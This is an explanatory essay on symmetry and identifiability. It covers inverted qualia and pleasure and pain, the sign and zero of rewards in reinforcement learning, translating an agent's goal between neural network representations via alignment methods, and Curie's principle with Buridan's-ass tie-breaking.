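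Let P be the map from objects to Jack's experiences, D the map from his experiences to his words, and *b* any one-to-one scrambling of the experiences. If Jill perceives with *b*P and speaks with D*b*⁻¹, the scrambling cancels and her words are the same as Jack's, since D*b*⁻¹*b*P = DP. They also agree on how similar objects are if Jill judges two experiences to be as similar as Jack judges the two that *b* maps to them.

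This explains why symmetry is irrelevant to the theorem. If *b* is not a symmetry, Jill's experiences have different relations from Jack's. The experience that is close to orange for Jack may be close to blue for Jill. The proof therefore assumes that an experience would remain the same experience if its relations to all the others changed. Functionalists deny this, so the theorem can't refute them on its own. Hoffman concludes that experiences are not identical to functional relations, but he already treats them as distinct when he sets up the problem with experiences as separate items between objects and words.

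Palmer is closer to Hoffman than the debate about symmetry suggests. Symmetries matter only if everyone has the same set of experiences with the same relations between them. Palmer points out that we could drop this condition. Your colour experiences might be of a completely different kind from mine, or you might have none. He proposes an "isomorphism constraint", according to which behaviour can reveal only the structure of someone's experiences. He compares this to projective geometry, where every theorem stays true if we swap the words "point" and "plane" throughout.

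*Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia* (Liu, 2024) compares inverted qualia to the hole argument in general relativity. Moving all the fields to different events would make no observable difference, and the same is true of moving all the relations and words to different experiences. Liu concludes that events and qualia are nothing beyond their places in a structure. As with events, one can also hold that experiences have an identity of their own. The agent would then have a meaningful goal but no way to tell whether it had succeeded.

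A person's own history provides more evidence. Palmer imagines a drug that swaps the pigments in two types of cone. Someone who took it would notice that blood now looked green and grass looked red, provided the drug didn't change her memories or her use of colour words. The agent can make the same kind of comparison if its patient lost her sight as an adult. "Give her the experience she used to have when she looked at tomatoes" has one translation because her memory identifies the experience, but a patient blind from birth has no such memory.

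### Permuting three colour channels

The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a physical duplicate of himself who has a blue experience wherever he has a red one. To model such a twin, suppose a colour experience is three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue, so that pure red is (1, 0, 0). There are six ways to permute these channels: the identity, three swaps of two channels, and two rotations. One rotation, ρ, turns red into green, green into blue, and blue into red. The other, ρ⁻¹, does the reverse.

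Suppose the twin's experiences differ from the original's by σ, the swap of red and blue, and we ask each of them to look at a tomato and imagine rotating red to green. The original has a red experience, applies the rotation ρ, which takes red to green and blue to red, and says "green". The twin has a blue experience, so if he also applied ρ, he would imagine red. He calls red experiences "blue", because he has them when he looks at the sky, so he would answer "blue" and his behaviour would differ from the original's.

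To give the same answer, the twin has to end with a green experience, which he also calls "green", so he must turn blue into green. This is the opposite rotation, ρ⁻¹. In general, when the original applies an operation *f*, the twin applies σ*f*σ⁻¹, and here σρσ⁻¹ = ρ⁻¹. Neither can notice that they respond to the same instruction with opposite rotations.

An operation *f* is equivariant if *f*(τ*x*) = τ*f*(*x*) for every permutation τ and every experience *x*. These are the operations that the original and all his possible twins can carry out in the same way inwardly and still behave alike. Turning a picture grey is equivariant, and so is replacing the amount in each channel with 1 minus that amount, as in a photographic negative. Swapping red and blue is not, because rotating the channels before the swap gives a different result from rotating them after it.

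Equivariance limits what an operation can do to a colour. If a permutation leaves a colour unchanged, it must also leave unchanged whatever the operation turns that colour into. Swapping green and blue doesn't change pure red, so an equivariant operation can turn red into cyan, pink or grey, but not into orange, which contains more green than blue. Grey can only become a shade of grey, since every permutation leaves it unchanged.

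The permutations move experiences but not words, so a rule that names experiences in the same way for every twin must give red, green and blue the same word. The twins can still name colours because they remember examples. The question "Does this look like a tomato?" compares two experiences, and a permutation that changes both doesn't affect the answer. The remembered tomato therefore links the word "red" to a kind of object, but it doesn't determine which feeling goes with the word.

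Palmer showed that real colour experience is less symmetric than this model. But the model still shows that an inverted twin could not do everything we do, in the same way, with different colours, though it is natural to assume that it could.

### Matching colour judgements without labels

Kawakita, Tsuchiya, Oizumi and colleagues tested whether people's colour structures match, using judgements of the similarity of 93 colours. Their method, unsupervised alignment, takes only two groups' tables of similarities and searches for the pairing of colours that makes the tables agree best. An ordinary comparison would instead assume that one group's red corresponds to the other's red and check whether the similarities agree.

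For groups of people with typical colour vision, the best pairing matched red with red, blue with blue, and so on. The researchers could not align colour-blind people's judgements with those of people with typical colour vision in this way. In earlier work, they had aligned human judgements with those of two language models, and GPT-4 matched people with typical colour vision better than the older GPT-3.5 did.

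If swapping red and green were an exact symmetry of the similarities, the correct pairing and the swapped one would have fit equally well. The method's success therefore suggests that human similarity judgements are asymmetric enough to identify the colours, even without questions about purity. For the agent that designs eyes, this asymmetry rules out the rival translations that come from symmetries of colour space.

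The experiments can't show that two people's experiences feel the same. Jack's and Jill's tables would align perfectly no matter how we scrambled Jill's experiences, because the scrambling leaves her judgements unchanged. A good match with a language model shows only that the model's answers have a similar structure, which isn't evidence that it sees colours.

### Two ways to invert pleasure and pain

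People rarely mind whether others see red as they do, but it matters far more whether someone else's apparent pleasure is really pain. Campbell (2000) connects the two questions in *Physicalism, qualia inversion, and affective states*, arguing that colour experiences are partly made up of feelings, so inverting the colours would also invert those feelings. Because emotions are closely connected with behaviour, the inversion would probably show. If red is exciting and green is calming, for example, someone with the two swapped might find a lawn exciting.

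Campbell's argument works only if an inverted feeling would change behaviour. A believer in undetectable inversion can reply that the feelings and their effects are swapped together, so that the person finds the lawn exciting but acts calm. We therefore have to ask whether feelings can come apart from behaviour in this way. Two different cases bear on this:

- **Same behaviour, opposite feeling.** A man burns his hand, pulls it away, cries out and asks for a painkiller, but the burn feels to him as pleasant as a warm bath feels to us. Warm baths feel terrible to him, and he looks forward to them.
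- **Same feeling, opposite attitudes.** Two people get exactly the same sensation from a very hot curry. One wants more, and the other wants it to stop.

The curry raises a dilemma about what makes an experience pleasant. If pleasantness depends only on the sensation, the curry is equally pleasant for both people, although one of them hates it. If it depends on the attitude, the same sensation is pleasant for one person and unpleasant for the other, so the badness of pain doesn't come from how it feels. One way out is to treat the unpleasantness as part of the feeling. The two people would then share the taste and the heat, but their whole experiences would differ. This seems to describe such cases well, but it doesn't settle whether the unpleasant part could occur in someone who sought it out, as in the first case.

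Feelings raise some of the same problems as colours. Suppose we arrange feelings on a line from the worst pain to the greatest pleasure, with neutral between them. Reflecting the line around neutral preserves all similarities if the two ends are equally far from it. If the worst pains are more extreme than the best pleasures, the reflection fails, just as swapping yellow and blue fails because yellow is lighter. The reflection also fails if we include what each feeling makes people do, as long as "seek" and "avoid" keep their meanings.

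### The sign and zero of reward

The sign of a reward is partly a convention, although a reward-maximising agent's rewards seem to form a natural scale from bad to good, with negative rewards as pain and positive ones as pleasure. Suppose one programmer writes an agent that maximises a reward R, and another writes an agent that minimises a cost C = −R. Any action with the highest expected total reward also has the lowest expected total cost, so the two agents always choose the same action (if they break ties in the same way).

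They also learn in the same way. A common method keeps an estimate V of the future reward from each state. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′ and receives reward *r*, it calculates the prediction error

δ = *r* + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, and adds a fraction of δ to V(*s*). In the cost-minimising agent, every reward, estimate and prediction error has the opposite sign, so each update is also the exact negative of the original. A stored value of −1 therefore means nothing until we know whether the agent seeks low numbers or high ones. Flipping both the numbers and the rule for choosing only redescribes the agent. Flipping the numbers alone turns it into an agent that seeks whatever it used to avoid.

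The zero is even harder to identify. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 runs forever and chooses at each step between a reward of −2 and one of −1. If we add 3 to every reward, it chooses between 1 and 2. Every policy's discounted total rises by 3/(1 − γ) = 30, so the best choice stays the same. If the sign of the reward measured feeling, adding 3 would turn constant misery into constant happiness without changing the agent's choices. Adding a constant is potential shaping with the same potential in every state.

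Adding the constant can still affect behaviour in two ways.

- **The agent can stop.** As in the earlier maze example, raising every reward can make an agent keep going instead of stopping. This effect disappears if we also add 3 to the reward for each step spent switched off. Being off is then worth 30 instead of 0, and staying on is worth at most 20 instead of −10.
- **The agent is still learning.** Suppose its estimates all start at 0, and it always takes the action that looks best. With negative rewards, any action it tries soon looks worse than an untried one, so it tries both. With positive rewards, it may find the action worth 1 first and never try the other. Starting all the estimates 30 higher removes this difference.

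An agent's choice whether to stop shows how it ranks continuing against being switched off, but not whether continuing feels bad. An animal in pain may struggle to stay alive, and someone content with life may risk it for a cause.

The prediction error is a better candidate for having a natural zero. Adding 3 to every reward and 30 to every estimate leaves δ unchanged, because 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0. It is zero when events turn out exactly as the agent expected. We can also describe its sign without a convention, because one kind of error makes the agent more likely to repeat what it just did and the other kind makes it less likely. But it would be a poor measure of suffering, because it is zero when someone suffers a dreadful pain exactly as they expected.

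### What "reduce suffering" means when only structure defines it

Suppose a designer tells an agent to reduce suffering and defines suffering by structure alone, without reference to anyone's actual feelings. This works only if a feeling's role in motivating behaviour determines whether the feeling is good or bad.

The man with the burned hand gives us a reason to think that feelings are necessarily connected with motivation. He begs us to stop something that feels wonderful to him, and he would thank us for a bath that feels terrible. He would sincerely describe his burn as agony. We can perhaps imagine a person who calls green "red" for his whole life, but it is much harder to imagine that this man is enjoying his burn. Without a necessary connection between feelings and motivation, it would also be a remarkable coincidence that injuries usually feel bad and food usually feels good.

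However, motivation and pleasure do sometimes separate. Someone with an addiction may go to great lengths for a drug she no longer enjoys. This suggests that the role that matters is more complicated than seeking and avoiding, and may include what people say about an experience while they are having it. It does not show that a feeling could have the whole role of pain and still be pleasant. Hoffman's cancellation works as well for pleasure and pain as for red and green, but it needs a parallel assumption, that pain would still be pain if it had the role of pleasure. This assumption is less plausible for pain than for colour.

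If the role fixes the sign, the designer can define suffering as whatever state has that role. The goal then has one translation, because the role doesn't depend on the sign convention in a system's memory. The role may not supply a zero, so the designer still has to specify one if the agent must judge whether a life contains more suffering than pleasure. The definition may also include systems that feel nothing, such as a thermostat, which acts to end the state of being too cold. The designer therefore needs a separate condition to exclude them.

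If an experience's role doesn't determine whether it is pleasant or unpleasant, the structural goal has a rival translation that is its exact opposite. For each world in which burns hurt, there is one with the same behaviour in which they feel pleasant, and an agent that reduced "suffering" there would be removing pleasure. Averaging the two translations with equal weight gives every outcome a value of zero, so the agent would have no reason to do anything.

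Equal weights are hard to justify, however. Let *p* be the agent's credence that feelings match behaviour in the usual way, and suppose an inverted feeling is as strong as the original. If U is the utility under the usual translation, the expected utility is

*p*U + (1 − *p*)(−U) = (2*p* − 1)U.

For any *p* above one half, this ranks actions in the same order as U. With *p* = 0.9 it equals 0.8U, so the doubt makes suffering count for less against the agent's other goals but doesn't change which actions would reduce it. If *p* varies from one kind of creature to another, the agent will give more weight to the creatures whose feelings it is more certain about.

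The designer has some evidence about *p* from her own case, since she knows that burns hurt and that she avoids them. Palmer assumes that two clones with identical nervous systems would have the same experiences, and infers that people who are biologically alike in the relevant ways probably do too. By the same reasoning, her own case is weaker evidence about creatures less like her. This evidence also depends on her not being inverted herself. If she were, she could define suffering as "what I feel when I burn my hand", and her instruction would be worded like anyone else's, but an agent following it would reduce pleasure.

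## Translating a goal between learned representations

It can be hard to find the part of one neural network that corresponds to a given part of another, even though we can read every number inside both. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, the activations of its units, which we can treat as a point *x* in a space with one dimension per unit.

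Suppose an agent's world model is a network A, and its goal is a direction *v* in the activation space of one layer. The utility of a situation is *v* · *x*, where *x* is the layer's activation vector, so the agent wants *x* to lie as far as possible along *v*. For example, *v* might be a direction its designers found in which *x* moves when someone is telling the truth. If the agent replaces A with a new network B, it has to find the direction in B's space that has the same meaning.

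### Symmetries of the weights

Even a single network has many equivalent internal representations. A typical layer computes *x* = *f*(W*z* + *b*) from its input *z*, and the next layer multiplies *x* by a matrix C. Training sets the weights W, *b* and C, while *f* is a fixed function that replaces each negative number with zero. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units. If we replace W with PW, *b* with P*b*, and C with CPᵀ, the activations become P*x*. The next layer computes CPᵀP*x*, which equals C*x*, so the network's outputs stay the same. The units of a 4,096-unit layer can be ordered in 4,096! ways, or about 10¹³⁰²⁰.

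These symmetries are harmless if the goal vector *v* is reordered in the same way as the units, because (P*v*) · (P*x*) = *v* · *x*. The agent mistranslates the goal only if it copies *v* number by number into a network whose units are in a different order.

Some parts of a network also allow rotations. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention layers determine how much each word affects the others by taking the dot product of a query vector *q* and a key vector *k*. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, point out that rotating both vectors in the same way leaves *q* · *k* unchanged. Another pair of matrices in each attention layer can also be rotated together without changing the layer's output, so there is a continuous range of equivalent networks. Their analysis covers the original transformer. Many newer models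 turn queries and keys by an angle that depends on a word's position, which rules out most of the query–key rotations.

Several features of a network's design and training single out particular directions:

- The function *f* acts on each unit separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter-turn then gives (0, 1). If we make the quarter-turn first, we get (1, 1), which *f* leaves alone. The order matters, so the quarter-turn is not a symmetry.
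- Layer normalisation subtracts the average activation from every activation and rescales the result. This removes the direction in which all activations are equal, but rotations of the other dimensions can survive. *DuoJEPA* (2026) notes that a reflection of those dimensions then becomes a rotation if we also reverse the unused direction. In the same way, we can turn over a paper cut-out of a left hand to match a right hand.
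- Adam, a widely used optimiser, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. If the slope of the error is (1, 0), its first step is proportional to (1, 0). If we rotate the slope by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), the step is proportional to (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long. Adam doesn't change which networks are equivalent, but it affects which of them training reaches.

None of these features distinguishes one unit from another, so the permutations remain.

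Separately trained networks may differ by more than the order of their units. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tested how much of the difference reordering could remove. Averaging the weights of two trained networks usually produces a poor network, because unit 17 in one does not correspond to unit 17 in the other. They reordered the units of one network to match the other before averaging. With image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they found cases where the error did not rise anywhere along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They also gave a counterexample showing that reordering does not always work this well.

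Zhang and colleagues extended the method to transformers. They match ordinary units by comparing their incoming and outgoing weights, and use a formula to find the best rotation for each attention layer. This improved the results of merging pre-trained transformers. Such methods can work without comparing activations because the networks share anchors, such as input pixels and output labels.

### Alignment with paired examples

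If the agent can run both networks on the same inputs, it can compare their activations directly. It first subtracts each network's average activation. If B then represents every input as *y* = Q*x*, where Q is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), the translated goal is Q*v*, because (Q*v*) · (Q*x*) = *v* · *x*.

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the Q that makes the total squared distance between Q*x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ as small as possible. In the notation used here, the formula given by Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, has three steps:

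1. Add up the matrices *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢᵀ over all the pairs, and call the total M.
2. Factor M as LSRᵀ, where L and R are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. Standard software does this.
3. Set Q = RLᵀ.

This works because minimising the distances is the same as maximising the sum of *y*ᵢ · Q*x*ᵢ, which equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of RᵀQLS. No entry of the orthogonal matrix RᵀQL can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when RᵀQL is the identity.

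For example, suppose A represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 2), and B represents them as (0, 1) and (−2, 0). The formula gives a quarter-turn, so the goal (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The first pair alone is enough to translate this goal, but not to tell whether Q is a rotation or a reflection. In general, exact pairs determine Q*v* if *v* is a linear combination of their *x*'s. If B differs from A only in the order of its units, a single pair is enough to determine Q, provided that every unit has a different activation.

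Real networks match this description only roughly. *DuoJEPA* fitted a rotation to paired examples from separately trained networks and used it to find each example's partner. The match was correct in 77% to 80% of cases for radiographs and medical reports, and in 83% to 84% for satellite images. A rotation fitted to shuffled pairs did no better than chance.

A more flexible map might fit better, but *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) warns that it can be unclear whether such a map reveals a shared structure or imposes one. If the map stretches the space, the rule for translating the goal also changes. When *y* = M*x* for some invertible matrix M, the goal direction *v* in A becomes (Mᵀ)⁻¹*v* in B, not M*v*.

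### Alignment without pairs

Suppose instead that the agent has activations from both networks but doesn't know which ones come from the same input. It could try to match their covariances, which describe how widely the activations spread in each direction. For example, suppose the activations in both networks are two-dimensional, with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. An orthogonal map that preserves these variances must send each axis to itself, but it can reverse either or both.

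| Map from A to B | Goal (1, 0) becomes | Goal (0.6, 0.8) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both axes alone | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Reverse the first | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Reverse the second | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Reverse both | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

By the counting formula, the goal (1, 0) has 4/2 = 2 translations and (0.6, 0.8) has four. In the worst case, an agent translates *v* as −*v* and tries to bring about the opposite of what it wanted. Ruling out reflections doesn't prevent this, because reversing both axes is a 180-degree rotation. In 768 dimensions with unequal variances, there are 2⁷⁶⁸ choices of sign. If the variances are equal, the covariances allow every rotation and reflection.

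Skewed data can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the first coordinate is −1 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2. Its average is 0 and its variance is 4, but the average of its cube is 12. Reversing the axis would change that to −12, so the agent can determine the axis's direction. If the second coordinate is independent of the first and equally likely to be 1 or −1, reversing the second axis is still a symmetry. The goal (1, 0) now has one translation, and (0.6, 0.8) has two.

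A single noise-free paired example with no zero coordinates would also determine every sign, in 768 dimensions as well as in two. An agent that aligns networks without paired examples should therefore try to get a few to check the result.

Skewness helps here only because we assumed that the map was a rotation or a reflection. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that, without such an assumption, there are infinitely many ways to mix several independent factors together without changing the distribution of the data they produce. For example, we can scatter points evenly over a square, draw a disc inside it, and rotate each concentric circle in the disc by an angle that depends on its radius. The points are still evenly scattered, but inside the disc each new coordinate depends on both old ones. We can't tell from the data alone which coordinates are the original factors.

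### Symmetries of the data

The swirl in the disc changes the distances between points, so an agent that knew the right distances could rule it out. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) work out when distances are enough. They assume that both networks describe the same data without losing information, along with some further technical conditions, and prove that unpaired data determine the correct map exactly when the data have no symmetry other than the identity. A symmetry here is a rearrangement of the possible data that preserves the distances between them and how common each kind is.

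A symmetry of the data is a bigger problem than a symmetry of the weights. Reordering a network's units changes only how it stores information, and better matching can undo the reordering. But a symmetry of the data produces rival maps that fit the unpaired data equally well, so no better matching method can distinguish them.

Syrota and colleagues tested the theorem with points on a sphere. One model recorded the points as they were, and the other recorded them after a rotation. When the points were spread evenly or gathered around one centre, the method could not recover the rotation. When they were gathered around three unequal centres, an arrangement with no symmetry, it recovered the rotation to within 5 degrees.

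They also prove that exact symmetries are rare, since an arbitrarily small bump in the distribution can break one. However, some training methods spread a network's representations evenly over a sphere, so distances on that sphere can't distinguish one rotation from another. The researchers therefore measure distance by how much the reconstructed data change along a path between two points. For pairs of image models with different training assumptions, the correlation of these distances between the two models was above 0.97, compared with 0.71 and 0.61 for straight-line distances. Their method correctly matched 87% of test images of clothing across such models, while the best earlier method without pairs or labels matched 6.5%.

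Near-symmetries can still make the method fail. Photographs of faces are almost as common as their mirror images, and the method succeeded in 28 of 35 runs on a collection of celebrity photographs. In the seven failed runs, the maps sent 87% to 99% of faces to their own mirror images and at most 11% to themselves. An agent using such a map to translate the goal "make people look to their left" would make them look to their right, as in the Ozma problem. Passing one clearly asymmetric photograph through both networks would usually reveal the mistake. But if B had learned to represent a face and its mirror image identically, more photographs would not help, because nothing in B would correspond to the goal.

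Accidental irregularities can serve as anchors too. Syrota and colleagues show that if both networks have processed the same inputs and only their order is unknown, the distances almost always determine the matching, even if the inputs came from a perfectly symmetric distribution, and that three points were enough on the sphere.

### Translating text embeddings

Researchers first aligned learned representations without paired examples to translate words. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau et al., 2018) presented a method that rotates the word vectors of one language onto those of another without a dictionary. Word vectors are easier to align than representations of whole sentences, because languages have limited vocabularies that mostly refer to the same things.

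Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea to text embeddings, vectors that summarise the meaning of a passage. Their system, vec2vec, learns to translate the embeddings of one model into those of another. It tries to meet several conditions:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding there and back should return it to where it started.
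- Two passages should be as similar after translation as before.

As with the colour judgements, these conditions can identify the right translation only if the embeddings are asymmetric enough.

Each version of vec2vec learned from two sets of a million passages, with no passage in both sets. In tests on new passages, a translation succeeded if the correct target was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated embedding. Between models built on different base networks, vec2vec succeeded for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair of models. Standard matching methods scored about 0%, even though they were given the candidates. For one pair of models, removing the condition about similarity reduced vec2vec's accuracy from 91% to 0%.

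The failures matter more for an agent that has to rely on the translation. When Jha and colleagues tested translations between different base networks on medical records, accuracy fell to between 1% and 60%. For CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. The researchers used the best of several runs, but an agent without paired data would need another way to recognise a good run.

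Dar's simpler alternative to vec2vec groups each model's embeddings into clusters, matches clusters between models by their similarities to the other clusters in the same model, fits a map by Procrustes alignment, and then refines it. The method needs about 60,000 passages instead of 2 million and matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy. Since the map is close to a rotation, the models' embeddings seem to differ mainly in orientation. However, all of these models learned from text that people wrote, so their similarity is weak evidence about an agent that learned from very different data.

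### A controlled test with arithmetic

The symmetries of real text are hard to determine exactly, so Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, used arithmetic, whose symmetries they could calculate. They trained a small transformer to do sums in two "languages" that shared no symbols. The numbers ran from 0 to 112 and then wrapped around to 0, like hours on a clock. Nothing in the training data showed which symbols in the two languages meant the same number.

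Addition alone leaves the labelling of the numbers ambiguous. We can rename each number *x* as *kx* + *d* in questions and *kx* + 2*d* in answers, and every sum is still correct, because (*ka* + *d*) + (*kb* + *d*) = *k*(*a* + *b*) + 2*d*. There are 112 possible values of *k* (it can't be 0) and 113 of *d*, so there are 12,656 relabellings.

We can apply the counting formula to the goals "the answer is 0" and "the answer is 1". The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect each answer in one language and tested it in the other, where guessing would be right half the time. The table gives averages over 20 networks for each kind of training.

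| What the network learned | Relabellings | Translations of "0" | Accuracy for "0" | Translations of "1" | Accuracy for "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | 113 | 49% | 113 | 49% |
| Addition, taught as two tasks | 12,656 | 113 | 49% | 113 | 55% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 1 | 85% | 112 | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 1 | 81% | 112 | 52% |
| Addition and choosing the larger number | 1 | 1 | 78% | 1 | 77% |

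The classifier worked well in the other language only when the answer had a single translation. Subtraction identifies zero, because any number minus itself is zero, but it doesn't identify the other numbers. Choosing the larger number identifies all of them because it depends on their order. Teaching addition twice gave the network more examples but no new relations, so it removed none of the ambiguity.

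Even when only one translation is possible, training may not find it. When the network learned both addition and choosing the larger number, it represented matching answers in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means identical directions). But when Riemenschneider and Frank gave it a sum in one language and made it answer in the other, it was right only 12.5% of the time.

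### Features and explanations that are not unique

A designer might define a goal using a feature from a sparse autoencoder rather than an arbitrary direction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can understand many of these features, so "keep this feature active" looks like a clear goal.

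Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the dictionary depends on the random initialization. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and matched each feature in one with a feature in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its match had a similar enough direction and two matching methods agreed. For a small language model and dictionaries of about 33,000 features, 42% were shared, compared with 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B and dictionaries of about 131,000 features. When they trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

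Symmetry of the weights can't explain this, because the matching already allows for features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many different solutions that training can reach. Some of the missing features are meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another was a vaguer feature for characters inside longer words. An older kind of autoencoder gave more consistent results. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

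An agent that keeps the same network can avoid this problem by storing the feature's direction in the network's own space, which doesn't change when someone trains a new dictionary. If it changes networks, it can translate that direction using paired examples.

A goal may also refer to a step in the network's reasoning. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation of a network's behaviour can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They listed every part of the network that could compute XOR alone, and every way of reading the units in each part as logical steps such as AND and OR. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations.

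The number of explanations grew with network size, from a median of 38 with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently from these small networks. They also suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control what the network does.

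That is reasonable when the goal concerns the network's output, because all the explanations agree on the output. It does not help with a goal such as "keep the AND step true", because one explanation may contain an AND step where another has an OR step or none. To avoid counting trivial variations, the researchers also counted two readings as one if they differed only by swapping true and false, but that swap reverses the goal of an agent that wants a step to be true.

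## Acting when both the goal and the situation are symmetric

An agent may know exactly what it wants and still face a tie when it has to act. Suppose it is in room 0 of the ring, with an apple in each neighbouring room. It wants an apple and doesn't care which. A reflection swaps the two apples and swaps the actions "clockwise" and "anticlockwise", but leaves the agent where it is. The goal and the situation are both symmetric, so neither gives the agent a reason to go one way rather than the other.

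### Curie's principle

In 1894 the physicist Pierre Curie wrote that when causes produce effects, "the symmetry elements of the causes must be found in their effects". He was studying crystals, whose properties must share any symmetry common to the atomic lattice and the fields acting on it. Philosophers now usually apply his principle to earlier and later states. In *Curie's Principle and spontaneous symmetry breaking*, Earman (2004) says that if deterministic laws have a symmetry that leaves the initial state unchanged, that symmetry also leaves the final state unchanged.

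The proof is short. Write F(*s*) for the state that follows *s* one step later. The laws have the symmetry σ if σF(*s*) = F(σ*s*) for every state *s*. If σ*s*₀ = *s*₀, then

σF(*s*₀) = F(σ*s*₀) = F(*s*₀),

so σ leaves the next state unchanged too. Repeating the argument covers every later state.

Suppose the model includes the agent's own body and decision process, and both are mirror-symmetric. If the agent stepped clockwise, the reflection would then change the state. A deterministic agent of this kind can therefore never reach either apple.

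If the laws involve chance, the same argument applies to probabilities. Each outcome is as likely as its mirror image, but the agent can still end up on one side. *Curie's Truism* (Norton 2016) gives the example of a spherically symmetric atom that emits a particle. Every direction is equally likely, but the particle flies off in only one, which breaks the symmetry. Curie's principle therefore holds if the effect is taken to be the probability distribution, but not if it is the single emission.

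Norton concludes that the principle is a tautology, and that we can usually make it succeed or fail by changing what we call the cause and the effect. Suppose a ball is moving horizontally and starts to fall. Rotations about its initial line of motion leave its initial velocity unchanged, but they change its curved path. The principle seems to fail until we count gravity as part of the cause. Norton sees no general reason why an asymmetry must belong to the cause rather than the law. This criticism matters less for an agent, because its world model already specifies what is a state and what is a law.

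*The simple failure of Curie's principle* (Roberts 2013) gives a counterexample to Earman's version. Suppose we compress a spring with a weight on the end and release it. Time reversal keeps positions and reverses velocities, so it leaves the initial state, in which nothing is moving, unchanged. A moment later the weight is moving, so time reversal changes the state. The laws are symmetric under time reversal in the usual sense, since a film of the spring played backwards shows a possible motion.

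The proof above doesn't cover time reversal, because reversing a state and then running the laws forwards is not the same as running them forwards and then reversing the state. Roberts shows in an earlier draft (2012) that the history before the release is instead the mirror image in time of the history after it. The symmetries in an agent's world model do have to commute with its actions, so Curie's principle holds for them.

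### Where asymmetry comes from

Sometimes a symmetric system suddenly becomes asymmetric, which physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking. For example, a straight rod under an increasing load eventually buckles to one side. Earman explains why such cases don't refute Curie's principle, using a bead that slides without friction on a hoop spinning about its vertical diameter. At low speeds, the bead's only stable resting place is the bottom of the hoop. Above a critical angular speed of √(*g*/*R*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *R* is the hoop's radius, the bottom becomes unstable and there are two stable resting places, one on each side.

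For a hoop with a radius of 10 centimetres, the critical speed is about 1.6 turns per second. At twice that speed, the new resting places are about 76 degrees up each side. If the bead starts exactly at the bottom and perfectly still, it will stay there at any speed. In practice it is always slightly off centre or moving slightly, and above the critical speed this small asymmetry grows until the bead visibly slides up one side.

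According to Earman, an unexplained asymmetry must come from an asymmetric initial state, from laws that lack the symmetry, or from a failure of determinism. An agent that needs to break a tie has the same options. It can use an asymmetry in its own body or memory, follow a rule that favours one side, or toss a coin.

### Picking and choosing

A utility function that passes the invariance test can't break the tie. Let *s* be the current state, and suppose that σ leaves *s* unchanged and turns action *a* into action σ*a*. The expected utility of *a* is

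Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) U(*s*′),

where the sum covers every possible result *s*′. Each result *s*′ of *a* has a counterpart σ*s*′ that is an equally likely result of σ*a* and has the same utility. The two actions therefore have the same expected utility. The same is true of any set of actions that such symmetries turn into one another.

An agent whose goal and situation are both symmetric faces the problem of Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. A hungry ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. *God's problem of multiple choice* (2005) lists other versions, including two equally long roads to the same place and two fresh dollar bills. The dollar bill example comes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whose *Choice without preference* (1959–60) examines the history and logic of the problem.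 Rescher argued that we can reasonably select an option without preferring it, and that random selection is the only wholly satisfactory way to do so.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described the same kind of decision in "Picking and Choosing". In their terms, people choose when they decide for reasons, and pick when they are strictly indifferent between the options. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans, and thinks that picking is very common. The agent on the ring chooses to get an apple, because it has a reason to prefer one to nothing, but it can only pick which apple to get.

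A lone agent can pick any of the equally good options without loss, but it may lose a great deal if it keeps looking for a reason to prefer one. The philosopher Otto Neurath argued in 1913 that refusing to toss a coin in such cases wastes resources and only seems rational (Stoeltzner 2001, *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass*).

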